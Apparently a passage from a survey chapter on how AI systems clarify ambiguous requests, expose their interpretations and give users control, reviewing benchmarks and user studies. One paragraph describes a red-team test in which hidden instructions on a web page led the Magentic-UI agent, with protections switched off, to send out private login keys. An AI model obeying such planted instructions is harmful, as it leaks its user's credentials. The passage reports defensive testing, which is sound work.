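At 90% confidence, this comes to 0.6, so the system should ask. Acting at once is better only when 4*p* − 3 is greater than 0.8, so *p* must exceed 0.95. If a wrong action loses only 0.2, acting is worth 1.2*p* − 0.2 and the threshold falls to about 0.83.

The example assumes that the question always settles the matter. Suppose instead it does so only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the system acts on its original guess. Asking still reduces the value to the user by 0.2 either way. With the expensive error, asking is then worth 3*p* − 2.2, and acting at once is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.8. A system that asks poor questions should therefore ask less often, even if its doubts are justified.

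To apply this rule, a system needs to estimate how likely its interpretation is to be right, how serious an error would be, and whether its question would help. Current systems often get the first and third estimates wrong, and they usually have no estimate of the second.

### Why systems stay silent

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask questions when programming tasks lack information. The researchers deleted one to three details from each of 419 tasks. For example, "Output the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. For each missing detail, they wrote a question that would recover it. On every turn, the model had to either ask one question or write the code. If its question matched one on the list, the model got the answer. Otherwise, it was told that nothing about that point was ambiguous.

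On average, a task needed about 1.65 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, Qwen3-235B 0.46, GPT-5 0.70, GPT-4o 1.26 and DeepSeek-V3.2 1.54. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than necessary, at 2.22, but many of those were not the questions the task needed.

Fang and colleagues gave useful questions a higher score the earlier they came. A useful question on turn *i* earned 1/log₂(*i* + 1), which is 1 on the first turn and 0.63 on the second, and they divided the total by the best possible score for that number of turns. This favors models that stop early, since a model that asks one useful question and then writes code gets a perfect score even if two other details are still missing. Even so, the highest average was 0.30, from DeepSeek-V3.2. On tasks with two missing details, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time.

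Letting a model reason for longer before it replied didn't help with incomplete tasks. With its reasoning mode on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions about these tasks and solved fewer of them (34.3% instead of 38.2%), though it solved slightly more of the complete tasks (50.0% instead of 48.8%). The model may have used the extra reasoning to work out an interpretation it had already settled on.

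The models were probably right not to ask questions in some cases. In one task, a program adds cards to a stack of 100 or removes them, and the deleted sentence guaranteed that the stack would never be empty. Since the task allows at most 100 operations, a careful reader could work that out without asking. The model failed because it made an ordinary mistake and started its code with an empty stack. The benchmark therefore somewhat overstates how many questions the models needed to ask.

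A model can also fail to ask because it has high confidence in a wrong interpretation. A common way to estimate *p* is to have the model write several programs for the same request and run them on the same inputs. The system asks if the programs behave differently, because the request is then probably ambiguous, and goes ahead if they behave identically. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested the assumption behind this method with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B.

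The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and other researchers had made their descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Incomplete descriptions made the programs more varied on average. But for between 50% and 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten of the model's programs behaved identically. For between 23% and 55% of the tasks, all ten were wrong in the same way.

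For example, one of the original MBPP tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the task's tests expected the largest whole number. The model's choice is sensible, and many users would have wanted it. Richter and Papadakis count it as wrong because the benchmark fixes a single intention, so their percentages don't measure how often real users would be disappointed. The results still show that a user with the less obvious intention would get no warning.

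Agreement among samples measures how certain the model is, not how likely it is to have understood the user. In the worked example, a system that took ten matching programs as proof would set *p* close to 1 and act, even if its interpretation was wrong.

Drawing more samples helps the system find other interpretations, but slowly. If a model produces a second interpretation one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance that it will not appear in ten samples. If the model produces it one time in a hundred, the system needs about 300 samples to be 95% sure of seeing it. Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 samples per task would raise the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 378 tasks from about $1.30 to more than $391. Sampling also can't reveal an interpretation that the model never produces, even if it is the one the user had in mind.

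They also simulated whole conversations, in which GPT-4.1-mini asked questions as long as its draft programs gave different results, and another language model answered as the user. On the ambiguous tasks, the share solved rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with about 76% for the original descriptions. In 23% of the tasks, GPT-4.1-mini returned a wrong program without asking anything. When it did ask, it based its questions on differences between its drafts. If two drafts share a basic misunderstanding but treat an empty list differently, the system will ask about the empty list rather than the misunderstanding.

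### Why more questions don't always help

Agents have more opportunities to ask, because they can stop partway through a task. To study this, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, which gave 285 incomplete versions. They ran agents on these to see whether the missing information mattered. They then gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user, which had the missing information and answered only questions about it.

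The following figures are for two of the benchmarks. In MCP-Atlas, agents have to choose and use outside software tools, and in SWE-Bench Pro, they repair code. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | MCP-Atlas: solved without and with the tool | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | SWE-Bench Pro: solved without and with the tool |
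|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

These are large gains where the agents asked, though on MCP-Atlas no agent matched its score on the complete tasks, which was between 87% and 100%. Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models too little, partly because GPT-5.2 gained the least per question on two of the three benchmarks. Gain per question is a doubtful standard because it favours a model that asks once about an obvious gap and then fails everything else. On SWE-Bench Pro, asking helped GPT-5.2 solve 22 more tasks in every 100, which would be well worth the interruptions for most users. On the third benchmark, which simulates office work, it asked in 87% of runs and gained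 only 6.5 points, so asking that often looks much less sensible there. Whether an agent asks too much depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which Pu and colleagues leave for future work.

One experiment varied what an agent was told about the user's availability. Across 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions when told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, 186 when given no such note, and 266 when told that the user was waiting to help. Compared with having no way to ask, average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 points respectively. The first 62 extra questions therefore added 6.6 points, while the next 80 added only 2.3. A designer can evidently adjust how much an agent asks with one sentence, but the last questions it adds may improve progress very little.

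Pu and colleagues used a language model as a judge to classify the problems with the agents' questions. The most common problem was quality, usually because the agent had combined several questions into one. The judge flagged quality problems in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained a question and 45% of the Gemini 3 Flash runs. A compound question is harder to answer but may save the user a second interruption, so it isn't always a fault. Poor targeting is more serious, and the judge found it in 35% to 47% of runs. GPT-5.2 also misinterpreted the user's reply in 30% of its runs, which made even a good question useless. These models date from 2025, but the newer agents in PersonaCUABench also targeted most of their questions poorly.

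Questions also fail when the user can't answer them. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from software bug reports and studied the questions a system asked about them. The system asked all its questions before starting work, and GPT-5 played the user, answering from the complete report. People could reasonably answer "Which Python version?", but someone who has only noticed a bug is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run.

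As the number of questions grew, the agent's success levelled off and sometimes declined, and the user could answer a smaller share of them. The extra questions may not have caused this, because the model chose how many to ask and may have asked more about the vaguest reports. A comparison between models is more informative. Of 250 reports, the agent solved 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% when given the complete report. With GPT-5 asking an average of 5.1 questions per report, it solved 35.6%. With Clariti, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained to ask questions, it solved 36.8% with an average of 3.0. The difference in success is three reports and could easily be chance, but Clariti asked about 40% fewer questions.

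Clariti also asked about different things than GPT-5 did. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated that error messages and similar evidence of the failure were the most useful kind of missing information, although their ranking was very uncertain. Clariti asked for this evidence in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5, which most often asked for steps to reproduce the bug.

They also claim that unanswerable questions harm the result by cluttering the agent's context. Their evidence is a version of Clariti trained without a reward for answerable questions, which had a success rate of only 24.4%. That is still slightly above the rate with no questions, so it shows that the questions did little good, not that they did harm. Answerable questions made up 34% and 37% of the two versions' questions, a difference that seems too small to explain the 12-point gap in their success rates. Both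 answerability figures may also be too low, because a real user could often run a command and paste in output that the original report never contained.

### What answering questions does to the user

All of these experiments used simulated users, who don't get tired, form impressions of the system or decide whether to read the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied what happens after real people answer a system's questions. They recruited 180 participants online and gave each three everyday decisions from a set of six, which included choosing an apartment, planning a trip to New York and buying a smart lock. Half answered two questions before each response, and the other half got the response straight away.

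Each decision had three parts, and each part had a stated requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week (the requirement), either by the participant or by a professional (the preference). The questions covered only preferences, for two of the three parts, and the response then followed the participant's choices. The software picked one of the preferences at random for the part without a question, and for all three parts in the group without questions.

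Each participant saw three responses, one correct and two that each broke one stated requirement. In the lock example, a participant who had chosen to install the lock themselves might get a recommendation for self-installation with delivery in two weeks. The requirements stayed on the screen next to the response, so participants could find the fault by comparing the two.

| | No questions | Two questions |
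|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Faulty responses where the participant later reported having noticed the fault | 50% | 40% |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, and those in the last two were not (*p* = 0.14 and *p* = 0.075). So Zheng and colleagues have good evidence that participants who answered questions spent less time on the responses and accepted more of them. They have weaker evidence that these participants caught fewer faults, since the differences were in that direction but the experiment was too small to settle the question.

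Acceptance rose by about the same amount for correct and faulty responses. Without questions, participants accepted correct responses 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and with questions the gap was 24 points. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept responses without making them any better at telling correct responses from faulty ones. Part of that willingness was justified, because the responses suited them better. Participants who had answered questions asked for changes to suit their preferences in 11% of cases, compared with 19% in the other group.

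Participants who answered questions were more likely to accept a faulty response when a question had covered the part containing the fault (60%) than when none had (43%). They were also less likely to name the fault (23% compared with 37%). Both differences were significant. The 43% is close to the 39% in the group without questions, which suggests that most of the extra acceptance came from faults in parts that the participant and the system had just discussed.

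Grounding could explain this. A participant who says they want to install the lock themselves, and then sees a plan for self-installation, has sound positive evidence that the system understood that preference, but not the rest of the request. If participants treat the whole topic as settled, they won't go back to the delivery date. Their ratings fit this account. On seven-point scales, participants who answered questions felt better understood (5.4 against 4.9), were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7). Their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

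But the design can't show that the questions caused this effect. Participants who answered questions also got a response that matched their preferences, and they might have scrutinised such a response less even without the questions. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a group that received personalised responses without being asked questions first, for instance by using preferences collected at an earlier session. Zheng and colleagues think both contribute. They also note that people who have already considered the options may simply read faster. The distinction matters less for product designers, since a system that asks about preferences will normally use the answers.

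Nothing was at stake for the participants, and the requirements weren't their own. People spending their own money might check more carefully, but they would seldom have a list of their requirements beside the answer. Other kinds of error may also be harder to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error.

By a rough calculation, the questions have to prevent a quarter of the faulty answers to make up for the reduced scrutiny. Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers are faulty when the system asks nothing. If users accept 39% of those, they end up with about 8 faulty answers. If they accept 52% after answering questions, they end up with the same number only if the questions have reduced the faulty answers to 15. Some agents in the experiments by Pu and colleagues reduced their failures by much more than a quarter. GPT-5.2, for example, failed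 on 58 of the 100 incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks when it couldn't ask and on 26 when it could. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not achieve a reduction of a quarter on SWE-Bench Pro.

The comparison overstates how much questions help, though, because the agents in those tests failed for lack of information, which a question can supply. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the results violated requirements that the request had already stated, and no question about preferences would have prevented that. Asking can therefore make a result fit the user's unstated wishes better while making the user less likely to notice that it ignores a stated one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system should compensate by checking its answer against the stated requirements, especially in the parts it has asked about.

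## Can the system show its interpretation in a form the user can correct?

A system can show the user how it understood the request and let them correct it, instead of asking questions. This gives the user something specific to react to. Researchers have tried this with plain-language steps, test cases and written specifications. It seems to work best when the interpretation is short and closely tied to what the system will do. People often read only part of a long specification, and agents don't always follow it.

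### One spreadsheet request, step by step

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) presents a spreadsheet tool that turns requests into code and then turns the code back into plain language. Its technique is called grounded abstraction matching. "Abstraction matching" is the problem of phrasing a request at a level of detail the system can handle reliably. The technique is "grounded" because it gives the user an example based on their own request and the code the system wrote.

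In the main example, a journalist has a table that gives each astronaut's total hours in space and a comma-separated list of their missions.

1. She types "calculate average mission length".
2. The tool sends this request and the table to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, which returns a short Python program.
3. The tool runs the program and adds a column of results. The journalist never sees the code.
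4. The tool translates the code into numbered steps, using fixed rules instead of a language model. Here, the first step creates a column called "Mission Length", and the second divides "Space Flight (hr)" by the count of "STS" in the "Missions" column.
5. She changes the second step so that it counts the commas and adds one. The tool joins the steps into a new request, and Codex writes a new program.

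The journalist suspected a mistake because some cells in the new column were blank. Codex had counted missions by looking for "STS", the prefix for Space Shuttle flights, so anyone who had never flown on the Shuttle had a count of zero. Other rows would have looked normal but been wrong. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, one of them on a Russian Soyuz, so his average is 1,653.5 hours, but the faulty program would have counted one mission and given 3,307. The second step reveals this error too, without the journalist having to check Acaba's row.

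Liu and colleagues tested the tool with 24 people, most of whom had some programming experience. Half used the version just described. The other half used a version that left the area for steps empty and told them to break the task down themselves, choose the type of result they expected, and check that the request didn't depend on outside knowledge. The comparison is demanding because the second group also got help, based on standard advice for writing prompts.

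Everyone in both groups completed all three tasks. The group with translated steps took about 33 minutes on average and the other group about 28, a difference that could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues also found no significant difference in the number of requests, reported workload or usability ratings.

The way people rewrote their requests suggests that the steps helped them recover from failures. In one task, participants had to find houses that met three criteria, and the code often checked only one or two. People who could see the steps tended to recognise a partial answer and build on it, whereas the others were more likely to discard it. Across all tasks, people who could see the steps moved on to a next step 19 times, and the others did so 7 times. In another task, one participant saw immediately that the code had counted Super Bowls hosted by New Orleans instead of those its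 team had won.

Participants also said in interviews that the steps made them more confident in the results and better able to steer the tool. Seven of the 12 people who saw the steps reused wording from them in later requests. However, both groups gave their own performance the same median rating, so the questionnaires don't confirm the gain in confidence. Since everyone succeeded, the study also can't show that the steps led to more correct results. The steps may have a larger effect on tables too long to check by eye, but those in the study had only about 25 rows.

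### Why one description can serve three purposes

Terry and colleagues use this tool as their example of a surrogate process. The system first produces a result in its own way, then works backwards to a simpler description of how to produce the same result, or one close to it. The user changes the description, and the system tries again using the new version.

In the journalist's second step, a single line helps with specification, process and evaluation. It shows that the system misread "mission" as a Shuttle flight. It gives the calculation and lets her change it, so she has some control over the process. It also explains the blank cells, which helps her evaluate the result. The line serves all three purposes because the task is a calculation, and a precise description of a calculation also describes what its result means. By contrast, a description of how a diffusion model removes noise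 from an image wouldn't tell the user much about whether the picture will contain two moons.

Wording that works for a model can also confuse its users. Liu and colleagues replaced "string", the programmer's term, with "text", which ordinary spreadsheet users would understand, after checking that Codex still interpreted it consistently. Python starts counting at zero, so its "position 1" is the second item in a list. The tool therefore added one to such numbers before showing them to the user and subtracted one before sending them back.

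### When the description is wrong or incomplete

If the description is wrong but the code is right, the user may change a program that was already working. An accurate-sounding description of faulty code is probably worse, because it gives the user little reason to check the code. The 180-person experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that people already check less once a system appears to have understood them.

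Translating the code by fixed rules reduces this risk, since the steps depend on the code, not on what the user asked for. A language model asked to summarise its own code could say that the program counts missions, as the journalist wanted, when it counts "STS". But fixed rules cover only the operations their designers anticipated, and Liu and colleagues' tool failed to explain the code for 13 of 159 requests.

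Even accurate steps didn't always lead back to the same program. When Liu and colleagues submitted the steps unchanged, the new code produced the same output only about 85% of the time. Editing one step may therefore change something else as well.

Sometimes the code doesn't contain the process. When one participant asked for average flight hours, Codex wrote a list of numbers directly into the program instead of calculating them. A translation of that program can show the numbers, but not how the model arrived at them.

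Omissions are harder to notice than errors, even for experts. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a formal specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But it didn't require the result to include *all* the shared elements, so an empty result would always satisfy it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct outputs and seeing which altered ones the specification still accepted.

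### Tests that the user confirms

A concrete example can expose such a gap quickly. Few people would agree that the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] have nothing in common. TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri helped to develop, uses examples like this to find out what the user wants. It asks a language model for several candidate programs and several tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. It then runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that best separates them:

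score = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

Here, passes and failures are the numbers of candidate programs that pass and fail the test. If two of five programs pass and three fail, the score is 2/3, and either answer from the user eliminates at least two programs. If all five pass, the score is 0, because the answer wouldn't help choose between them.

If a user asks for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might propose a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who wants each shared element listed once says no, and TiCoder drops the programs that keep duplicates. The user can also mark a test as undefined if the program doesn't need to handle its inputs.

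*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with 15 Python programmers, many of them PhD students. For each of three tasks, participants had to pick the one correct program from five candidates. They worked once without tests, once after confirming or rejecting two tests, and once after supplying the outputs for two tests themselves.

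| | No tests | Confirming or rejecting tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the programs correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, and so was the drop in cognitive load for both kinds of test. The rise to 64% and the differences in time were not significant. Participants who answered the tests correctly had three or four programs left to choose from instead of five, which made the choice easier. But a random guess would be right 20% of the time with five programs and at most 33% with three, so the shorter list probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The researchers had also chosen tests that would catch at least one faulty program, and a working system might not find tests as good.

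One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw a test with the list [1, 2, 4, 6] and the answer 0 correctly approved it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Confirming an answer was easier than working one out, but Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the system had proposed it. A wrong answer from the user eliminates every correct program.

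Users would have to reject proposed tests quite often. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier evaluation of TiCoder, found that the first proposed test matched the intended behaviour in only 61% of problems on one benchmark and 73% on another. Fakhoury and colleagues later found that one answer from a simulated user raised GPT-4-32k's accuracy from 67% to 82% on one of these benchmarks, but the simulated user never made a mistake.

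Tests also reveal little about process, because programs can pass the same tests while using different libraries or very different amounts of computing time. And TiCoder can use a test to choose between programs only if the programs produce different results. Richter and Papadakis found that programs often produce the same results, even when the request is flawed.

### Specifications that agents draft

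A few translated steps or tests cannot cover a whole application. In spec-driven development, before the agent writes any code, it and the developer agree on written documents, usually a specification of what to build, a plan for building it, and a list of tasks. The specification normally includes acceptance criteria, which are conditions the finished software must meet. The documents cover what to do, how to do it and how to check it, much like a surrogate process. However, Liu and colleagues' tool derives its steps from existing code, while these documents are written before the code, and the agent may not follow them.

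*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, discussions on Reddit and 266 active software projects. Agents wrote most of the specifications, while people supplied the intent and reviewed the drafts. Some practitioners said that reading a draft showed them how the agent had understood the request and what they hadn't yet decided themselves. A question about one missing detail can't do this as well, because it covers only what the system has flagged as possibly unclear.

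Most of those interviewed thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), an article promoting the method, cites studies in which specifications refined by people reduced errors by up to 50%. But one team quoted by Agarwal and colleagues used the method for months and couldn't prove that it improved their code. With the method, the team's runs typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long. The 50% figure is the best case and not a typical result, though one team's experience doesn't refute it.

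The method also depends on people reading the specifications. Most of the interviewed practitioners who used such tools, rather than built them, read only parts of the specifications or had other agents review them. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all three, and the tests will then pass because they check for the wrong thing.

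Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied 18 pairs of students who had to build applications this way. Agents added at least 69% of the 277 specifications. The students declared only three as handwritten, and the origin of the rest is unclear. One request for a specification was just "you can write the spec". The specifications credited to agents were longer than the others and more likely to include acceptance criteria, so a complete-looking document did not show that a student had thought the requirements through.

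In a survey of 33 of the students, only a third agreed that the specification was truly theirs. About half agreed that it described the system they wanted, and about half said they had noticed when the agent deviated from it. The students had a week to produce 100,000 lines of code, which discouraged careful reading. Professional developers may do better, though Agarwal and colleagues found some of the same habits among them.

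A specification can also become wrong after someone has approved it. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a login session that should expire after 30 minutes. If the agent writes code that allows 60, the code has drifted from the specification. If the team later decides on 60 and changes only the code, the specification is out of date. An automated check can detect the mismatch in both cases, but a person has to decide which number is right. The students revised only 12% of their specifications after implementation began.

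### When correcting the interpretation is worth the effort

Correcting the interpretation usually takes less work than correcting the result when one misunderstanding affects many parts of the result, or when the user can't edit the result directly. The journalist could fix a whole column by changing one line, and she didn't need to know Python. But if a system writes a good letter with the wrong date, it is quicker to change the date than to edit a description of the letter and generate it again, which might also alter paragraphs that were fine. Terry and colleagues similarly say that programmers can often edit a nearly correct code suggestion at least as efficiently as they could edit the specification.

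The user also has to read the interpretation when it is right, which takes longer the longer it is. The specifications credited to agents in the student projects had a median length of 677 words, or about three minutes of reading. Suppose that one in five drafts contains a serious misunderstanding and that readers notice half of these. Ten reviews would then take 30 minutes and catch one misunderstanding. Reviewing saves time only if fixing that misunderstanding in the finished software would have taken more than half an hour longer than fixing it in the draft. It easily could for a payment system, but probably not for a script that someone will run once. The journalist's two steps take only a few seconds to read, so checking them would be worthwhile even if it rarely revealed a mistake.

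Developers seem to make a rough version of this calculation. Agarwal and colleagues found that most skip specifications for small tasks, bug fixes and one-off scripts. Size is an imperfect guide, though, because a one-line change to when sessions expire can affect many other features. Some practitioners decided by risk or uncertainty instead, which fits the calculation better.

On large projects, agents soon produce specifications and code faster than people can review them. Handing the review to another agent saves time but removes the point at which a person decides what the software should do. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people at least write or approve the acceptance criteria, even if agents produce the rest. Most of the practitioners who set or checked these criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, didn't describe verification as a problem. This is only an association among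 a small group of volunteers, and it doesn't show that their software had fewer defects.

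## How much should users see and control of how the system works?

Users gain most from control over a system's method when they have a limit or preference that the system can't determine, such as which sources it may use. The case for control is weaker in other situations. In several studies, people who could inspect and edit an AI's steps felt better able to steer it, but the studies seldom found a significant reduction in errors, and some people made correct plans worse. The reasoning a system displays can also leave out what influenced its answer.

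### When the method matters even if the result is right

An agent that takes the price of an aquarium pass from a blog instead of the aquarium's own site may find the price its user asked for, but only by luck, and the same method may give a wrong price next year. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a Microsoft research agent of the same name that browses the web and writes code. In a study described in the paper, one participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site, and said this defeated the point, but still trusted the result.

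Safety can also depend on how the system does a task. The Magentic-UI team switched off the agent's protections and had it visit a web page containing hidden instructions for AI systems. By varying those instructions, they got the agent to send out private login keys. A user who only wanted a summary of the page might have received a good one without knowing that the keys had been sent. With the protections on, none of the team's 24 attacks and risky requests succeeded.

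Money is a simpler reason, since two methods can reach the same answer at very different prices. Learning and authorship matter when the user wants something besides the product. A student who receives a finished literature review hasn't practised judging papers. A researcher may want to write her own argument because she could accept every word of an agent's version and still feel that it wasn't her work.

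### Limits on the method and control over steps

Terry and colleagues divide process alignment into two parts: means alignment, in which the system uses an acceptable method, and control over particular steps. People often need only the first. "Use only the aquarium's own site" is a limit on means, and a user can set it without knowing how the agent searches. Magentic-UI lets users list the websites it may visit, and it has to ask before visiting any others. The software enforces the list, so the user doesn't have to watch the agent to know that it is staying within the limit.

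A system can also give users control over the process without helping them predict what that control will do. The image generator Midjourney has a "chaos" setting, which affects how much the images for one prompt differ from each other. Users can't see how a value will change the images until the images arrive, so they can only learn the setting by trying it repeatedly. Terry and colleagues also found no way to limit the means Midjourney uses to produce an image. They suggest it could, for instance, let users ask for images that draw only on work by female artists.

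*PromptPaint* (Chung and Adar, 2023) offers finer control, modelled on the way painters mix and layer colours. Users can switch prompts partway through generation and apply different prompts to different areas of the canvas. Someone making the picture of a cowboy on an airless planet could describe the landscape first and switch to a prompt about the space suit later. A diffusion model generates an image in stages, so the switch changes the prompt for the stages that remain. Users still have to guess what a switch at a given moment will do, and offering these controls doesn't show that they help people make better pictures.

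### Editing the steps of a data analysis

Data analysis is a firmer test than image-making because the answers can be wrong. For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Of the participants' 106 steering messages, 36 corrected an assumption the system had made. The researchers therefore built two tools that displayed the AI's assumptions and let users edit them.

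The *stepwise* tool worked through the analysis one step at a time and let users edit the assumptions and code for each step. The *phasewise* tool covered the whole task in three editable parts: the assumptions, then a plan, then the code. For comparison, a chat tool solved the task all at once, and users could correct it only through follow-up messages.

Eighteen people proficient in Python did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had chosen and altered the tasks so that the AI would fail without help, and it failed in all ten trial runs of every task on every tool. One task was to find Nivea's five highest-rated products, and the AI overlooked the company's sub-brands and mishandled the ratings column. Participants knew they were supposed to find such mistakes. When they said they had finished, the experimenter checked the answer and gave a hint if something was still wrong.

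| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed after a participant claimed to be finished | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Participants felt significantly more in control with the two editable tools and found it easier to intervene and to verify the result. However, neither the number of hints nor the time taken differed significantly. Participants received slightly fewer hints with the editable tools and left fewer tasks uncompleted with chat, but both counts are too small to mean much. With all three tools, experienced programmers who had been warned about mistakes still declared tasks finished when their answers were wrong.

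The interviews suggest why editable steps helped less than people felt they did. One participant looked at assumptions more critically when they were editable, and tended to accept fixed ones without question. But this helps only with assumptions that appear on the screen. If the AI hasn't considered sub-brands, its list may not mention them, and the user has to think of them unaided. Changing an early step also made the tool regenerate everything after it and discard any edits the user had made there, so participants avoided some changes they would otherwise have made.

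### Why people trust a faulty plan

Agents raise the same issue with more at stake, since a mistaken step may send a payment. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people recruited online six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a flight and setting an alarm. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a numbered plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action in a simulation. Of the four groups of 60 to 64 people, one could only watch, one could edit the plan, one could check and correct each action, and one could do both. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had faults.

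Users can easily miss errors in a plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tests ways of making people think harder about AI plans, distinguishes plans that leave out an essential step, add a needless one, or put steps in an illogical order. The plan in the currency task by He and colleagues had a subtler fault. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in a single step. Since the agent carried out only one action per step, it skipped one of them. The tutorial had explained this rule, but a user who didn't have it in mind would see nothing wrong with the plan's wording.

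He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, the results imply that between 79% and 97% trusted each faulty plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each correct one. Reading the plans therefore barely helped people tell correct plans from faulty ones. He and colleagues thought this was because all the plans seemed plausible, with a clear, logical structure that covered most of the request. One participant who had mostly left the plans alone said "they looked fine".

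Some of that trust was reasonable. On a credit card task, the agent got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, despite a fault in the plan. He and colleagues count trust in that plan as misplaced, but a participant who expected a correct outcome would usually have been right. The currency task is better evidence of misplaced trust, because the agent never succeeded with the original plan and at least 80% of participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it.

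A general wariness of AI may not protect people from this. Three-quarters of the 16 spreadsheet users in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) worried about missing errors they would have caught by hand, but half of the 16 said they would defer to an AI's statistical recommendation over their own hunch.

### How edits make a good plan worse

The table shows the share of participants who ended with a correct result in three of He and colleagues' six tasks, and the average across all six.

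| | Only watched | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped a few people succeed in the currency task, where checking each action did not help because nobody could add a missing step once execution had begun. In the alarm task, the chance to edit significantly lowered success because the plan was already correct and people made it worse. The other two correct plans also got slightly worse after editing.

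The most likely reason is that users couldn't see how the agent would turn the text into actions. A line that looks unnecessary may contain a time or account number that an action needs, and deleting a line also removed every line under it. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times, and some complained that the plans were far too detailed. We can't tell from these counts which edits were harmful, so this explanation is unproven. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step while the user edits, which would at least let users see the effect of a deletion.

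In the Japan trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people checked each action, the success rate rose from 6% to only 23%. Averaged over all six tasks, the differences between the groups were not significant. The experiment supported none of the researchers' four predictions about trust and performance.

Involvement also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence in the plans and results. He et al. treat the loss of confidence as a drawback, but it may have been reasonable, since nearly half of all the results were wrong.

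GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model when the paper appeared, and it got about a third of the tasks wrong even with a perfect plan. Current agents should do much better, so the percentages don't apply to them. Better agents also weaken the case for editing, because more of the plans that people edit will already be right. If editing fixes one faulty plan in ten and spoils one good plan in ten, offering it to everyone does net harm once more than half of the plans are good. A system could reduce the harm by inviting edits only to the parts that depend on the user's preferences, which the user knows better than the agent does.

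### Changing the plan while the agent works

One participant in that experiment wanted to write a plan, test it and then revise it, but the fixed order of planning and execution didn't allow this. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a tool that does, *Cocoa*, which puts an agent's plan inside a researcher's own project document. The researcher can edit a step, take it over, run it on its own, correct its output and then change the steps that follow. After a search step, for example, she can delete irrelevant papers before the agent summarises the rest.

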